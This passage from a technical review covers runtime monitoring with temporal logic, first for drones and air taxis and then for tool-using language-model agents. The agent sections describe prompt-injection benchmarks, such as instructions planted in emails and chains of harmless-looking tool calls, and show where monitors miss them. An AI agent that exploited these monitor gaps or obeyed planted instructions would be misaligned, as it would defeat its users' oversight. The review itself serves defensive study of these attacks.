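The first attack used a legitimate command at a dangerous moment. In the DragonEye test, the attacker set a control parameter to an extreme value, and the aircraft began to pitch up and down. In 2000, a pilot sent such a command to a Predator drone by accident. It erased the flight software's settings in mid-air, and the $3.7 million aircraft crashed.

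Neither event alone is proof of an attack, because operators sometimes change parameters for good reasons and turbulence can also shake an aircraft. The rule therefore describes a command C followed by a lasting oscillation O:

C ∧ ◇[0,1200] □[0,300] O

The paper prints this formula with an outer □, which taken literally would require a new command at every step. R2U2 gives a verdict for each step, so the part shown here is enough. If one step lasts 200 milliseconds, as on the time axis of the published plots, the oscillation must begin within four minutes of the command and last a full minute before this rule triggers an alarm. R2U2 detected the attack, but only after that delay. A second rule, for faster oscillations, requires only 40 seconds. It also allows less time between the command and the oscillation, to reduce false alarms.

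The second attack was a hijacking. The attacker tried to connect to the aircraft, requested information about it, and then flooded it with commands to fly to a new destination. In the simulation, the operator had no simple way to regain control, because the attacker's commands immediately replaced any correction.

Four rules covered the stages of this attack, and one of them shows again how a formula can differ from its description. According to the paper, it permits at most one bad command in any ten steps. With R as the number of bad commands in a step, the condition inside the formula is:

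R = 0 ∨ ((R ≥ 1) U[0,10] (R = 0))

This condition is false only if bad commands arrive in eleven consecutive steps, so an attacker who sent one every second step would satisfy it. The other three rules and the Bayesian network might still reveal the attack.

In the third attack, false GPS signals led the aircraft away from its route while its calculated position stayed on course. The monitor had no measurement of the true position, so it relied on the growing difference between the GPS position and the one calculated from the inertial sensors. Poor reception in mountains or cities can produce a similar difference, so Rozier and Schumann recommend combining this sign with others, such as an earlier loss of satellite signals.

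The researchers estimate that they spent 26 hours writing and revising the rules and models for the three attacks, and another 90 hours on the experiments. The tests show that R2U2 can detect attacks its developers had in mind, but not how it would perform against an unfamiliar attack or how often it would raise a false alarm on an ordinary flight. The monitor received its sensor data through the flight software, so it could not have detected an attack that crashed that software.

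### From log files to a test flight at Volocopter

Volocopter wanted monitors that engineers could use throughout development, not just in a single demonstration. Baumeister and colleagues built such monitors with RTLola over three years. They tried each one in at least two of the four settings, and some reached a test flight.

| Monitor | What it checks | How engineers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Flight phase | Whether the aircraft is always in a recognisable phase of flight | To find critical points in logs, then in the ground station during a test flight |
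| Geofence | Whether the aircraft has crossed the boundary, and how soon it might | In the ground station, to inform the remote pilot |
| Remote control | Whether a supplier's system meets its requirements, such as switching to a backup controller within 200 milliseconds | To validate the product and provide evidence for certification |
| System checks | Battery level, voltage drops, acceleration and agreement between sensors | Before and after flights |
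| Collision avoidance | Whether a second sensor confirms the positions that other aircraft broadcast | To protect against false broadcasts |

The test flight used the VoloDrone, a cargo drone with a range of 40 km and a payload of up to 200 kg. The monitor sent its verdicts to the remote pilot's ground station and did not trigger any action itself.

The project's main finding was that the specifications stayed the same throughout development, while engineers had to connect the monitor to its data differently at each stage. Logs were text files, for example, but in-flight data arrived through a custom network protocol. The team therefore put a translation layer between the aircraft and the monitor. Before the monitor starts, this layer checks that the aircraft supplies every input in the specification. Engineers can then replace the connection without changing the monitor.

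The method partly explains this stability, because the team refined the requirements during log analysis and then kept each specification fixed. A later change would have invalidated the earlier tests. The finding is good evidence that one specification can serve from log analysis to flight, but it doesn't show that engineers get a rule right the first time.

Baumeister and colleagues don't report how many faults the monitors found or how many alarms were false. Volocopter's safety target is one failure per billion flight hours, too low a rate for a test flight to confirm. The project provides evidence that engineers can fit monitors into the development of a commercial aircraft.

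### Live flights with a hexacopter

The most detailed results from live flights come from the German Aerospace Center, whose researchers flew a hexacopter twelve times at an airfield near Cochstedt in October 2022. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes the flights. Schirmer, one of the team, also uses them in the thesis he defended in February 2026.

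One monitor checked whether the aircraft stayed within 10 m of its planned route. It also checked whether the aircraft came within 5 m of each of ten waypoints in order, with a limit of 30 seconds for each. The time limit has the same form as the takeoff rule. For waypoints 3 and 4, it could be written as:

□(at₃ → ◇[0,30] at₄)

During a live flight, the monitor detected that the aircraft took too long to get from waypoint 3 to waypoint 4 and never came within 5 m of waypoint 9. Neither violation appears to have been staged. The aircraft did stay close enough to its route until it had finished the mission and turned for home.

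It is less clear that either was a fault. The aircraft ended its mission at waypoint 9 as if it had arrived, which suggests that its autopilot counted a waypoint as reached from farther away than the rule allowed. If so, the monitor had found a mismatch between two definitions of "reached". That is worth finding, but the right response might be to change the rule.

Schirmer's results are maps of the flight, not measured detection delays, but the rule sets a minimum delay. In the simplified version he prints, a timer advances once per second and raises an alarm when it exceeds 30, so the operator receives the alarm about 31 seconds after the aircraft reached the previous waypoint.

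### Checking when to trust a person detector

The same flights tested a learned model for detecting people on a landing site. An air taxi could use such a model to decide whether to abort a landing. Mannequins replaced people in the tests so the aircraft didn't have to fly over anyone.

The monitor checked whether the model was working within its operational design domain, the conditions its developers had designed it for. The aircraft had to stay between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, fly no faster than 10 metres per second, keep the camera within 10 degrees of vertical, and remain inside a geofence. Like the speed rule, the limits on height, speed and camera angle are simple bounds with no deadlines.

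Torens and colleagues recorded 6,993 images and chose 587 at random to label by hand. They then calculated the model's precision and recall with and without the images taken outside the permitted height, speed and camera angle:

| Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Only those within the permitted conditions | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The labelled images contained 684 mannequins, so at a recall of 0.51 the model missed about 335 of them. Within the permitted conditions, it missed only 13%. The monitor's limits therefore separate conditions in which the model works fairly well from those in which it works badly.

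The size of the improvement depends on the choice of flights. Six of the twelve were deliberately flown outside the limits, either too high, too low, too fast or with a tilted camera. If an operator broke the limits on only one flight in twenty, the average over all flights would already be close to the higher figures, and the monitor would improve it much less.

The higher recall also leaves out any mannequins in the discarded images. The monitor warns the pilot that the model's output is unreliable, but it doesn't help the model find them, so the pilot has to check the camera image or abandon the landing. A missed person is the most dangerous error in a landing, and even within the limits, a 13% miss rate is high for a single image. The aircraft could hover and take many images, but this helps only if the model doesn't keep missing the same person for the same reason.

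For the last flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. A second monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, contrast and the number of sharp edges in each image. The first three measures were about the same with and without the tape, but the edge measure was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it. A threshold between these values would have caught every blurred image without a false alarm. However, this was a single flight with severe blur, and a slightly dirty lens would be harder to detect.

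Neither monitor was connected to the autopilot, and the researchers afterwards calculated the effect of discarding images. The results therefore show that monitoring can identify unreliable detections, but they do not show that it made a landing safer.

Schirmer describes another check on the person detector, also tested in flight. A lidar scanned for objects on the ground, and an RTLola monitor compared them with the model's detections in the camera image. The monitor confirmed a detection if the lidar had detected an object in the same place within the last 200 milliseconds, and otherwise marked it as false. In the published examples, it confirmed two mannequins and rejected one false detection.

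This check can only reject detections, so it can't find a person the model has missed, and a lidar error could make it reject a real one. It therefore reduces unnecessary aborted landings but not the more dangerous error of missing a person. The lidar also can't distinguish a person from another object of similar size, so a false detection could pass if a crate was in the same place. The formula that matches lidar positions to camera positions is accurate only within a certain range of heights.

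### Correct alarms with an inadequate response

Schirmer also used simulation to test the response to a geofence violation. When an aircraft crossed the boundary, the monitor triggered an emergency descent, and the aircraft had to land within a buffer zone outside the boundary. The tests covered three aircraft types, three heights between 60 and 140 m, and wind speeds from zero to 12.4 m/s.

| Aircraft | Emergency descent | Buffer (m) | Result |
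|---|---|---|---|
| Gyrocopter | Engine off, with the rotor turning freely | 1,200 | Left the buffer on some flights in strong wind |
| Two fixed-wing types | Parachute | 400 | Always landed inside the buffer |

The monitor detected the crossings, but the response failed because the engineers had underestimated how far a strong tailwind would carry a gyrocopter flying straight towards the fence. The safeguard would have seemed successful if only detections had been counted. The engineers could enlarge the buffer or forbid flights in such wind.

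Discovering this in simulation costs much less than crashing gyrocopters. But Schirmer points out that the simulator had not been formally qualified, so engineers would have to check its results by other means before relying on them.

### How strong the evidence is

The table summarises what monitors detected in the six main aircraft projects.

| Aircraft | Setting | Detected | Origin of the problem |
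|---|---|---|---|
| RMAX | Mostly simulation | Various failures | Injected or accidental |
| Swift | Recorded flight data | Failed laser altimeter | Real |
| DragonEye | Mostly hardware tests | Three attacks | Staged |
| superARTIS and backyard test | Log replay | Twelve fence crossings and many GPS errors | Real |
| VoloDrone | All four settings | No published count | Unknown |
| Hexacopter | Live flight | Two waypoint violations | Real, but perhaps a mismatch in definitions |
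| Hexacopter | Recorded images | Unsuitable flight conditions and a blurred camera | Staged |

In three of the six projects, monitors caught problems on real aircraft that had not been staged. Two of these cases come from recorded data, and in the third the problem may not have been a fault. The cases show that monitors can detect real faults with real sensors, but not what share of faults they catch, because nobody has a complete list of the faults that occurred.

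Recent evidence from outside aviation has similar limits. The strongest comes from Jäger and colleagues, who injected faults into a real wheeled robot. The spacecraft tests by Aurandt and her co-authors don't show whether the rules would detect a fault in space.

None of the six projects measured its monitor's false-alarm rate per flight hour. This is a serious gap because false alarms can halt a mission or cause an accident. The precision figures for the hexacopter are for the person detector, not the monitor.

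The missing false-alarm rate is also the easiest figure to obtain. Engineers could replay logs from many uneventful flights and count the alarms. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of r per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when T is about 3/r. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours, engineers would therefore need about 300 hours of logs without a false alarm. They would need to use logs that had not been used to set the monitor's thresholds.

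None of the projects flew the same missions with and without a working monitor. The closest is the comparison of the person detector's results with and without the discarded images. Simulations provide more direct comparisons, such as Beirami and Islam's comparison of an F-16 controller with and without a shield. The rescue of the F-16 student pilot was a real emergency, but a single rescue doesn't give a success rate, and it is evidence for automatic recovery in general rather than for temporal-logic rules.

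Comparing real flights with and without the monitor would take an enormous number of flight hours. In the earlier example, a drone has one accident every 1,000 hours without a safeguard and one every 50,000 hours with it. Even after 3,000 hours in each condition, engineers could expect only about three accidents without the safeguard and probably none with it. A more practical test would run the same simulated missions twice, with the same faults and wind, once with the monitor connected to the controls and once with it disconnected. Including flights without faults would also show how much harm false alarms do.

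## Monitoring agents built on language models

Temporal-logic monitors can also check agents built on language models. In such an agent, the model receives a task and chooses step by step which tools to call, such as one that searches a mailbox or one that transfers money. The trace is the sequence of user messages, agent replies, tool calls and tool results. It leaves out the model's internal computation, so a monitor can check what the agent does even if nobody can explain why the model chose it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes temporal logic as the dominant specification language in this area.

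### Rules about the past

The takeoff rule looks ahead to a deadline. Rules for agents more often look back, because they state what must have happened before the agent may act. One such rule is that the agent sends no payment unless the user has approved it since the last change. Past-time operators make this easy to write:

- **Previously:** σ, i ⊨ ●φ if i > 0 and φ holds at position i − 1.
- **Once:** σ, i ⊨ ◆φ if φ holds at some position j ≤ i.
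- **Since:** σ, i ⊨ φ S ψ if ψ holds at some position j ≤ i, and φ holds at every position after j, up to and including i.

The payment rule then becomes:

□(pay → (¬change S approve))

`pay` is true when the agent requests the payment, `change` is true when something about the payment changes, and `approve` is true when the user approves the payment. The table shows the rule applied to a trace of six events.

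| Event | What happens | True proposition | ¬change S approve | pay → (¬change S approve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent drafts a payment of $200 | change | false | true |
| 2 | The user presses "approve" | approve | true | true |
| 3 | The agent looks up the supplier's account | none | true | true |
| 4 | The agent raises the amount to $250 | change | false | true |
| 5 | The user writes "Thanks, I'll look at it tonight" | none | false | true |
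| 6 | The agent requests the payment | pay | false | **false** |

The user approved $200, but the change at event 4 cancelled that approval, so the payment violates the rule. The simpler formula □(pay → ◆approve) would have accepted it. "Once" (◆) is enough when nothing can cancel the earlier event. In an example from *AgentLTL* (2026), two runs end with the same answer, but only one contains the searches that support it. Only that run satisfies □(answer → ◆search).

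A monitor for "since" only has to store one bit, the operator's previous value, because φ S ψ is equivalent to ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ●(φ S ψ)). It never has to wait for later events, so if it receives the request before the tool runs, the software can refuse the payment at event 6.

The formula still has a gap, since one approval at event 2 would cover any number of identical payments. To make each approval good for one payment, an engineer can add a proposition, paid, that is true when the tool reports success:

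□(pay → (¬(change ∨ paid) S approve))

Using pay instead of paid inside the brackets would forbid every payment, because the request under review would count against itself.

The approval must also match the payment. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 advisories about faults, since fixed, in three agent products. In five cases, an approval remained in force after a change in the facts behind it, which is what the "since" is meant to prevent. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did. Preventing this requires a rule that refers to data. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds "for all" and "there exists" to MTL, so the rule can name a payee x and an amount m:

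□ ∀x ∀m (pay(x, m) → (¬change S approve(x, m)))

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, already offers rules of this kind. One sample rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits a transfer only if a confirmation has completed within the last five minutes and no invalidating event has completed since. Another makes an approval valid for a single transfer. The service records a request, a response or an error for each tool call, and evaluates the rules before it allows a new call. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can contain at most three temporal operators and look back at most 24 hours. If someone adds or updates a temporal rule, the service ends the active sessions, because their recorded history no longer matches the rules.

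### Exact records and interpreted messages

The monitor can read some propositions directly from a record, while others require someone or something to interpret a text.

| Proposition | Source of its truth value | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requested a payment of $250 | Record of the tool call | The record is incomplete |
| The tool deletes data | List of tools prepared in advance | A tool is in the wrong category |
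| The user approved the payment | Button press, or a classifier applied to the user's message | The classifier assigns the wrong label |
| The message discloses private data | Classifier applied to the message | The classifier assigns the wrong label |

Suppose users can also approve payments in writing, and a classifier mislabels the message at event 5 as an approval. The "since" condition then becomes true again, so the monitor accepts the payment at event 6. The monitor has evaluated the formula correctly, but the trace it used doesn't match the conversation.

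Let w be the trace with the true values and ŵ the trace with the classifier's labels. The monitor determines exactly whether ŵ ⊨ φ. Its verdict is also right for w if every label is right, but the risks of error can add up, as they can for conditions read from camera images. With 100 messages and a 1% risk of error for each, the upper bound on the probability of at least one wrong label is 100%, so the bound is uninformative.

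The actual risk depends on the formula. Consider a rule that the agent may not send anything to outsiders once private data has appeared in the conversation:

□(send_out → ¬◆private)

If the classifier wrongly labels 1% of harmless messages as private and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one such error in 100 harmless messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A single error makes the monitor block every later message to an outsider. If the conversation contains one private message and the classifier misses 5% of such messages, the monitor also misses 5% of the violations that follow, even if its logic is exact.

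In the payment rule, a false "approve" hides a violation, while a missed "approve" only causes a false alarm, so an engineer should accept only clear approvals. The effects are reversed for "change", so doubtful cases should count as changes. If users approve payments with a button, the monitor does not need to classify messages as approvals. Using the same language model for the agent and the classifier makes missed violations more likely, because both may treat the same vague message as permission.

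Several recent systems combine interpretation with an exact temporal check. TemporalGuard (Cohen and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a trace, as Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking. TemporalGuard turns each message into truth values for a set of propositions and checks past-time LTL formulas over those values.

*SpecGuard* (2026) does something similar to detect attempts to extract forbidden content from a model over several messages. Its formulas describe violations, so the monitor raises an alarm when one becomes true. They use only the operators "eventually" and "next", because separate propositions summarise the history, such as whether an objective from earlier in the dialogue is still active. This keeps the formulas simple, but part of the temporal reasoning happens outside the logic, and the monitor's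 exactness doesn't extend to that part.

Dividing the work this way can still be better than leaving all of it to a language model. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* compares LTL monitors with language models that judge directly whether a constraint was violated. Even when small models supplied the labels, the monitors matched or outperformed judges based on the most capable models. This is probably because a judge has to both interpret the messages and keep track of their order, whereas the monitor tracks the order without error.

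### Tests on recorded runs

The most detailed figures come from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They replayed recorded runs from three public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for MFOTL. The AgentDojo benchmark plants instructions in emails or other data to divert an agent from its task, STAC contains chains of harmless-looking tool calls that end in a harmful one, and R-Judge contains labelled records of safe and unsafe behaviour. Five general rules required approval before an agent deleted data, disabled protections, moved money, sent data out or changed a device's settings.

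| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (runs by GPT-4o) | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the benchmark |
| R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

MonPoly, its formally verified counterpart VeriMon and a third monitor flagged the same 347 chains on STAC, so an error in one program does not explain the misses. The low rate on R-Judge has a different cause. Most of its unsafe cases involve the meaning of a text, such as bad advice, which does not show in the sequence of tool calls.

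A false-alarm rate of 29% is too high for automatic blocking. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, only about one in 42 flagged runs would contain one. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review.

The results are also a poor test of temporal logic, because the recorded runs contain almost no approvals. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which sets the task, so the user can't approve anything later. The condition "once approved" is then always false, and the rule flags every risky action, just as a list of forbidden keywords would have. Approvals are more common in τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail tasks, where 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes anything. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure a detection rate.

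Even the exact records needed some interpretation, because software categorized each tool by keywords in its name. Its categories matched a hand-made list for 47 of 54 tools. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to identify acknowledgements, also matched the names of tools for the messaging service Slack. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. Unlike a classifier's error on a new message, a keyword error stays the same from run to run, so engineers can find it once and remove it.

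An alarm can prevent harm only if it fires before the harmful call runs. An alarm at the call itself is early enough if the monitor checks the request before the tool runs. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, usually one call earlier, and in another 17.7% it fired at that call. Some of the earlier alarms may concern unrelated risky actions, since the same rules often fire on harmless runs. On STAC, only 11.8% of the chains triggered an alarm before the last call, and 61.5% triggered one at that call. The experiment used replays, so it didn't measure how an agent would respond to a refusal.

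*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) tested Agent-C, a monitor that translates temporal constraints into first-order logic and checks them while the model generates its output, so that the model cannot complete a forbidden tool call. Across several benchmarks, the agents conformed to the constraints in every case and caused no harm, with modest extra computation. Such a design should achieve full conformance, so the absence of harm is the more informative result, because it also depends on whether the constraints cover the harmful actions in the benchmarks.

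### Comparison with rules for single calls

Most rule systems for agents check one call at a time. Kekatos and colleagues name AgentSpec and Progent as examples. A typical rule refuses transfers above a certain amount. Such a rule needs no history, but it can't distinguish two runs that end in the same kind of call. In one pair of runs from AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money both times. The account number appears among the past transactions in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the other.

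A temporal rule can make this distinction by requiring that the payee has appeared in the account data before:

□ ∀x (transfer(x) → ◆known_payee(x))

The researchers tested this rule, and a similar one for email recipients, against the general rules for the same actions.

| Task | Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Transfer requires approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
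| Banking | Payee must be known | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Office work | Sending data out requires approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Office work | Recipient must be known | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

In banking, the rule about known payees removed nearly half of the false alarms and about an eighth of the detections, though the samples of harmless runs are small. This difference is a better argument for the rule than the researchers' pooled result. Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the rule removed 75 alarms and added none, which they report as highly significant. But it could never have added an alarm, because it flags only transfers that the general rule would also flag.

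Programmers could write the same check by hand in a system that stores some history, but a temporal-logic rule is short, has a defined meaning and runs on an existing monitor. Temporal logic also has drawbacks, as AWS found when it extended Cedar, its language for rules about single requests, to create Dogwood. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Dogwood needs a stored history, and that evaluation can take longer as the history grows. Cedar's tools for analysing a set of rules mathematically don't work on temporal conditions. The events in the history must also be authenticated and have reliable time stamps.

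Another option is to have a second language model check the agent against a policy written in prose. *PolicyGuard* (2026) does this over whole conversations and gives the agent feedback. It needs no formulas, but it also lacks an exact definition of a violation, so no one can prove the checker correct.

Some rules apply to the whole run, such as that the agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. A check on a single call can't express such a rule, and a monitor can't report a violation while the run might still continue. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks these rules before the run starts. The agent first writes its plan as a short program, which the software translates into a finite model of all possible runs. A model checker then looks for a run that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the agent gets that run as feedback for writing a new plan. The model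 allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check may reject a safe plan. Rules that depend on values known only during the run must still be checked then.

The method also works for robots. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023), a language model proposes a robot's actions, and a monitor tracks their effects with an automaton built from LTL constraints. The monitor blocks any action that would lead to an unsafe state, and the system can give the model the reason and prompt it for a different action. The truth values of the propositions in the constraints may also come from learned perception, which can make errors.

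### Language models as part of the monitor

In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando argues that language models should also help with monitoring. A monitor gives exact verdicts, but it needs a formula, a sufficiently complete trace and, to predict violations, a model of the system. Language models can draft formulas, fill gaps in a trace and suggest what will happen next. For example, a model trained on driving logs might infer that a car will probably brake when a pedestrian is near a crossing. A predictive monitor could use this inference to estimate the risk of a violation earlier.

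Because such suggestions can be wrong, Ferrando wants monitor construction and rule enforcement to remain formal. If a prediction is unreliable, the monitor should discard it and return to its ordinary three-valued verdicts. According to Ferrando, this fallback ensures that the language model's errors never compromise correctness.

That is true if the predictions produce only warnings, which the monitor keeps separate from its verdicts. But Ferrando also suggests using language models to rule out future events so that a monitor can reach a verdict sooner. For example, if a language model rules out further takeoff commands once the drone has reached 600 ft, the monitor could return "true" for the takeoff rule, which it can otherwise never do. If the operator then orders another takeoff and the drone climbs too slowly, that verdict was wrong. The monitor can detect the mistake only when the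 excluded command arrives, so the fallback comes too late to protect anyone who has already relied on the verdict.

Ferrando also acknowledges that a moving drone would need a larger safety margin to allow for the time a language model takes to answer. Ferrando suggests using smaller models or predictors prepared in advance, but leaves open when the approach stops being practical.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* is a vision paper with no experiments of its own. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* implements a related idea with monitors that predict violations by sampling and intervene before they occur. For aircraft and cars, certification is another obstacle. Ferrando proposes that a monitor's explanations of rejected outputs could serve as evidence for regulators, but standards would first have to accept evidence gathered during operation. Responsibility would also have to be clear for cases where a language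 model makes a harmful suggestion and the monitor lets it through.
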